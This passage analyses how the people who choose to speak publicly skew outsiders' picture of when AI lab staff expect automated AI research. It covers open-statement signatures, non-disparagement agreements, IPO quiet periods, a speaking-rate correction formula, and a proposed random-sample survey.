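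People who decline to sign a statement rarely publish their reasons, so the best clues are the reservations of people who signed. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted, because he opposes regulatory capture and is wary of how governments might use such powerful technology. Danny Sawyer of Google worried that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant. A colleague with slightly stronger versions of these worries would have refused to sign, regardless of when they expected automated research.

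Some non-signers may have shorter timelines than the signatories. The AI-safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, argued after the Hugging Face attack that it wasn't rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. An employee who agreed with him could have found a request for future tools far too mild, while someone who expects slow progress could have found it unnecessary.

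### How company endorsement changes the cost of signing

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the statement within a day of its release. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI expressed less urgency, saying that pacing might be needed "at some point in the future".

A company's endorsement makes signing safer, because employees no longer risk contradicting their employer. It also makes a signature weaker evidence of conviction, because some people may sign to please their managers, especially when the chief executive's name is near the top of the list. But the pressure can't have been very strong at Anthropic, where nine out of ten people had not signed.

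Both companies endorsed the statement, so endorsement also can't explain why Anthropic's signing rate was three times OpenAI's. The difference might come from staff beliefs, Dario Amodei's personal signature, or the organisers' better connections to Anthropic.

If fear of their employers had kept many people from signing, we might expect a rush of signatures after the endorsements. The total rose by 190, or 17%, between 28 July and 2 August, and some of the new signatories worked elsewhere, such as Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. However, staff may have known before the launch that their leaders approved, since Amodei had already signed and OpenAI had helped with the wording.

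In akrolsmir's copy, roughly a third of Google's signatories are anonymous, compared with about a quarter of Anthropic's and a fifth of OpenAI's. This fits with people feeling safer giving their names when their company has endorsed the statement. But more than a hundred Anthropic signatories also stayed anonymous. Since their chief executive signed, many of them were probably more worried about public attention than about their employer.

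Some comments would still have been risky to make. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worries his company is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Criticising his employer in public is better evidence of conviction than a signature alone, but he doesn't say when he expects AI to automate research.

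## How the choice to speak distorts the picture

Nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign the July statement, and only a handful of people at any lab have published a forecast date. Most of what outsiders know about expectations inside the labs comes from people who chose to speak. Before a forecast reaches a reader, its author has to join a lab, stay there, have permission to talk, want to talk, attract a journalist or podcast host, and say something that others repeat. People who expect automated AI researchers soon may be more or less likely than their colleagues to get through each of these steps.

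Joining and staying determine what lab staff believe. The four later filters determine how well public statements represent those beliefs.

### Joining and staying

Selection in who joins the labs almost certainly makes their staff's timelines shorter than those of AI researchers in general. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that Anthropic, in its early days, gave priority to engineers and scientists who believed in a race to develop AI rapidly and responsibly. Dario Amodei told investors in November that the company had turned down technically gifted people who didn't fit its culture. By culture he meant public spirit rather than timelines, but a candidate who thinks powerful AI is forty years away would struggle to share the company's sense of urgency.

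This filter has probably weakened. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of the September staff had joined since then. The company has also made its staff rich. Weinberg reports that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million on average once they vest. Newcomers can't count on a gain like that, but the possibility appeals to people however soon they expect advanced AI, including those with no particular view about it.

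It is unclear how departures change the mix of views among lab staff. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning about what the labs were building, and departures like his leave fewer worried people on staff. But Andrej Karpathy, who expects AGI to take about a decade, also left OpenAI. Nobody has published a comparison of the timelines expected by staff who left and those who stayed.

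### Permission, willingness and attention

Top executives have the most freedom to speak. The Information reports that Altman and other OpenAI executives have a "long leash" in public, which some candidates to run the company's communications saw as a difficulty of the job. According to Campbell's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, Musk tweeted details of SpaceX's deal with Anthropic while SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, when companies are supposed to be careful about what they say. Lab leaders mostly predict fast progress and raise money on that prediction, so their freedom to speak probably makes the labs' timelines appear shorter.

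Companies may also hold back research that points to large effects from AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, including Tom Cunningham, now at METR, who wrote in an internal message that the team was more or less acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, OpenAI denies suppressing research and says it has expanded its economic work. If the allegation is true, outsiders may underestimate how much disruption some staff expect, though jobs in the wider economy are a different subject from automated AI research.

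Differences in who is willing to speak probably skew the picture towards short timelines more than differences in who is allowed to. Someone who expects automated researchers in two years has a more urgent reason to speak than a colleague who expects them in 2050. The best measurement of this effect comes from the LEAP expert panel, where people with ties to effective altruism were more than twice as likely to respond to the invitation as people without them, although such ties are only a rough proxy for short timelines.

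There is little evidence about how journalists and podcast hosts choose whom to interview. They presumably prefer people who make definite claims, at either extreme. Karpathy's "decade away", for example, became the title of an interview. Their choices probably favour people who predict short dates, because an imminent upheaval is bigger news than a distant one, but this is a guess. Researchers can introduce a similar bias when they choose participants. Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". This search could find critics of these ideas, but not people who don't take them seriously enough to write about them.

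Finally, forecasts tend to lose their caveats as they spread. In the argument after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that current models posed a low risk and that he was worried about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement. Most headlines left this out, according to The State of AI. A reader could easily conclude that he was afraid of the models already on sale. One case is weak evidence, but the Institute for Progress also dropped a caveat when it changed the July statement's "could be close" to "are close".

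### How speaking rates change what we hear

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff and 300 of them have short timelines. If 10% of those 300 speak publicly and 2% of the other 700 do, we hear from 30 people with short timelines and 14 without. Even if everyone who speaks is honest, 68% of the people we hear from have short timelines, compared with 30% of the staff.

We can also work backwards from the voices to the staff:

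true share = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the share of staff who speak that have short timelines, and *r* is the speaking rate of staff with short timelines divided by that of other staff. In the example *r* is 5, so each of the 14 speakers without short timelines represents five times as many colleagues as each of the 30 with them. The table gives the true share of staff with short timelines for several values of *r*.

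| Ratio of speaking rates, *r* | If 50% of voices have short timelines | If 68% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 81% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 68% | 90% |
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 82% |
| 5 | 17% | 30% | 64% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% | 47% |

Let *r* be how many times as likely staff with short timelines are to speak publicly as other staff. If 68% of those who speak have short timelines, most staff do only if *r* is below about 2.1, so a moderate difference in willingness to speak could account for the public majority. If 90% of those who speak have short timelines, most staff do as long as *r* is below 9, which makes the conclusion fairly robust.

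No one has measured *r* for timelines. The example's rates of 10% and 2% are realistic in size, since 9.6% of Anthropic's staff and 3.2% of OpenAI's signed the July statement. Those figures also show that two groups of lab staff can speak up at very different rates, though these groups are divided by employer rather than by the timelines they expect.

A large *r* doesn't require a large bias at any one filter, because the biases multiply. If staff with short timelines are 1.5 times as likely to get through each of the four later filters, *r* is 1.5⁴, or about 5. If one of the four instead makes them half as likely to get through, *r* drops to about 1.7. When we apply the formula to what readers encounter, *s* has to count appearances rather than people, so an executive quoted a hundred times counts a hundred times.

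### Limits that need no assumption

We can apply the response-rate limits used earlier for anonymous polls to the 2025 interviews, because those limits don't depend on *r*. Twenty of the 25 participants (80%) called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the 25 were 14% of the 182 people invited. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% (20 of 182), if none of the other 157 agreed, to 97% (177 of 182), if all of them did.

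The gap between these limits always equals the share who didn't take part, here 86 percentage points. Inviting more people doesn't narrow the gap if they accept at the same rate. A study with 7,280 invitations and 1,000 interviews would have the same limits, even though its sample would be forty times as large.

The range narrows a lot under the modest assumption that the share among those who weren't interviewed was within 20 points of the interviewees' 80%. The true share then lies between 63% and 97%. But the interviews can't show whether this assumption is true, so a reader would need some other reason to believe it. Even then, the range would describe the researchers whom Field and colleagues invited, many of whom worked outside the labs.

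### The case that short timelines are under-reported

So far we have mostly assumed that *r* is greater than 1. But lab staff have also faced legal and financial pressure to keep quiet. If that pressure falls mainly on people with short timelines, *r* could be below 1, and the public record would make staff look more sceptical than they are.

The best-documented pressure came from OpenAI's exit agreements. From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison (2024), reported that the agreement forbade people to acknowledge that it existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*),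 but the threat could still have kept people quiet.

OpenAI backed down on 23 May 2024, telling former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released a majority of past employees from the agreements, so some may still have been bound. *OpenAI Fallout* points out that anyone still bound couldn't say so.

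Anthropic's terms were milder. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said anyone who had signed was now free to say they had, and that Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, such as mutual agreements.

It isn't obvious which timelines such agreements suppress. A former employee could predict AGI by 2027 without criticising anybody. It would be riskier to add that the company wasn't ready, or to say instead that the company was exaggerating and that its models wouldn't do research for decades.

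Staff have gained some protection since then. According to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both updated their whistleblower policies, and California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require whistleblower protections. These changes help people who report wrongdoing, but they do much less for someone who wants to publish a forecast, because predicting automated researchers by 2028 isn't reporting wrongdoing.

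In 2026, share sales brought new restrictions on what companies could say. US law limits how a company can promote its shares while it prepares to sell them to the public, a time known as the quiet period. The SEC's *Quiet Period* says this lasts at least from when the company files its registration statement until SEC staff declare the statement effective. The SEC and the courts interpret "offer" broadly, to include statements that might generate public interest in the company, but companies may still release factual business information.

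Law firms advise companies to be careful about what they say when going public. Gibson Dunn's *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025) warns that the SEC may object even to statements about the growth of a company's industry, and that breaking the rules can force the company to delay its offering. Ropes & Gray (2024) says the restrictions also cover ordinary employees, not just managers.

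Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* says the quiet period ends 25 days after listing, which would mean Anthropic's runs until 14 December. OpenAI had also filed confidentially by June, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year,' the Information reports*. Altman wrote to staff that month that the faster recursive self-improvement looked likely to be, the more advantageous it could be to delay going public. An OpenAI employee who publicly predicts a fast takeoff is therefore also commenting on when the company might list.

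These rules probably discourage predictions of short timelines more than long ones, since a prediction that a company's models will soon do all its research could easily sound like promotion. They may be one reason staff so rarely give dates. But more than 500 Anthropic employees signed the July statement eight weeks after the draft filing, so the quiet period didn't stop them from discussing automated research in public.

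Equity also has mixed effects on whether staff speak. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must schedule sales at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60. An employee whose forecast upset investors could therefore watch the price fall without being able to sell. On the other hand, an employee with $66 million in shares could sell $6.6 million worth, before tax, on the first day and could then afford to lose their job.

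AI companies have their own reasons to prefer silence. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" among the possible consequences of its position on safety. In a 2024 open letter, former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies retaliated against people who raised safety concerns (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*).

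Fear of ridicule is a weaker explanation for silence inside the labs, because the participants who described it to Field and colleagues were talking about universities. Participant 6, a frontier lab researcher, said that leaders themselves raise worries about self-improving AI and encourage staff to think about them. Sceptics at such a company may be the ones who stay quiet. Ridicule from outside could still matter. Participant 1, also at a lab, defended the word "singularity" but admitted that people mock it.

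Lab staff have also spoken publicly on other controversial subjects. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief in March supporting Anthropic against the US government, according to *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026). *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* (The Decoder) reports that nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google signed an open letter criticising the Pentagon's negotiating tactics. The signatories are a small fraction of the workforce, but their willingness to sign makes it hard to believe that fear keeps nearly everyone silent.

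### What departing staff show

If current staff were hiding short timelines from their employers, we might expect people who leave to give earlier dates than those who stay. In the 2025 interviews, former lab researchers were less sure than current ones that there was a clear path to automated research. But only four former researchers were interviewed, and because the interviews were anonymous, current staff had less reason to hide their views.

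OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 was another test, because it freed people who had kept quiet to protect their equity. The Decoder reports that two more former employees spoke out around that time. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, had spent almost five years in policy research at OpenAI. She called for better decision-making, accountability, transparency and policy enforcement, among other things. Those concerns are about how the company behaved, and we can't infer from them when she expected AI to automate research.

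Daniel Kokotajlo fits the under-reporting theory better, because he has repeatedly published forecasts of short timelines since leaving OpenAI. But Karpathy has spoken just as freely and gives a much later date. It would be more informative to compare what the same people said privately before they left with what they said publicly afterwards.

The legal and financial pressures are real, but they seem to reduce the number of people who speak more than they shift the balance towards those with long timelines. For public forecasts with dates, *r* is therefore probably above 1. We can't tell from the evidence whether it is 1.5 or 10. If it is 10, then even when 90% of the people who speak have short timelines, a slight majority of all staff don't.

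### Why agreement among colleagues counts for less

If researchers joined Anthropic because they expected rapid progress, their agreement that it is coming is weak evidence, as it was at Conjecture. Any one of them may well be right, and may have studied the evidence carefully before applying. Her reason for taking the job doesn't make that evidence any worse.

Colleagues also learn from the same sources. Amodei gives Anthropic's staff two long talks a month, known as "vision quests", and sometimes posts his opinions on Slack, according to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026). He has also said that the company strictly limits who can see certain key information about AI progress. Many employees may therefore base their views partly on his without being able to check the most sensitive evidence behind them, and if he is wrong, they are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

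Shared errors make a crowd much less informative. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* forecasts is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. A hundred colleagues are as informative as about nine independent forecasters if the correlation is 0.1, and about three if it is 0.3. At 0.1, even an unlimited number of colleagues would be only as informative as ten. These correlations are invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

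### A survey that would fix most of this

In a good survey, each lab would give an independent survey organisation the names, roles and start dates of everyone it employed on a particular day. The organisation would draw a random sample within each lab and role, so nobody could volunteer and no impostor could take part. The labs wouldn't learn who had been selected.

The single-use codes suggested earlier for anonymous polls would keep names separate from forecasts. If the organisers had a staff list, nervous employees wouldn't have to prove their identity to a stranger. The organisers should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, because a table entry for three research managers at one lab could expose all three.

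Everyone would answer the same question about one milestone. The question could be when some company will have an AI system that can do the whole job of a research scientist at the respondent's lab, including choosing what to study, at no greater cost. The system would count whether or not the company lets it do the job, which separates what AI can do from what managers allow.

Respondents would give any percentage for the end of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050, with the remainder covering later dates and the possibility that it never happens. The organisers would publish the spread of answers for each company and role. They should collect all the answers within a couple of weeks, so that a new model or a report like METR's doesn't change people's minds halfway through.

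The organisers would need to follow up separately with people who didn't respond. Getting 120 answers from a random sample of them would help far more than getting another thousand from volunteers. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 staff, 400 respond, and 60% of those expect the milestone by 2030. The true share could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. The organisers then choose 150 of the 600 non-responders at random, and offer them more money and a phone call. If 120 of the 150 answer and 40% of them expect the milestone by 2030, the best estimate for all 1,000 falls to 48%. The range narrows to between 43% and 55%, ignoring chance variation in who was picked for the follow-up.

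The labs' lawyers might object to publishing staff forecasts during a share sale. The organisers could wait to publish the results until the quiet period ends, but OpenAI hasn't said when it will list, and the forecasts would age in the meantime.

The survey should also ask whether respondents have spoken publicly about their timelines in the past year. Comparing the answers of those who have and those who haven't would give the first real estimate of *r*.
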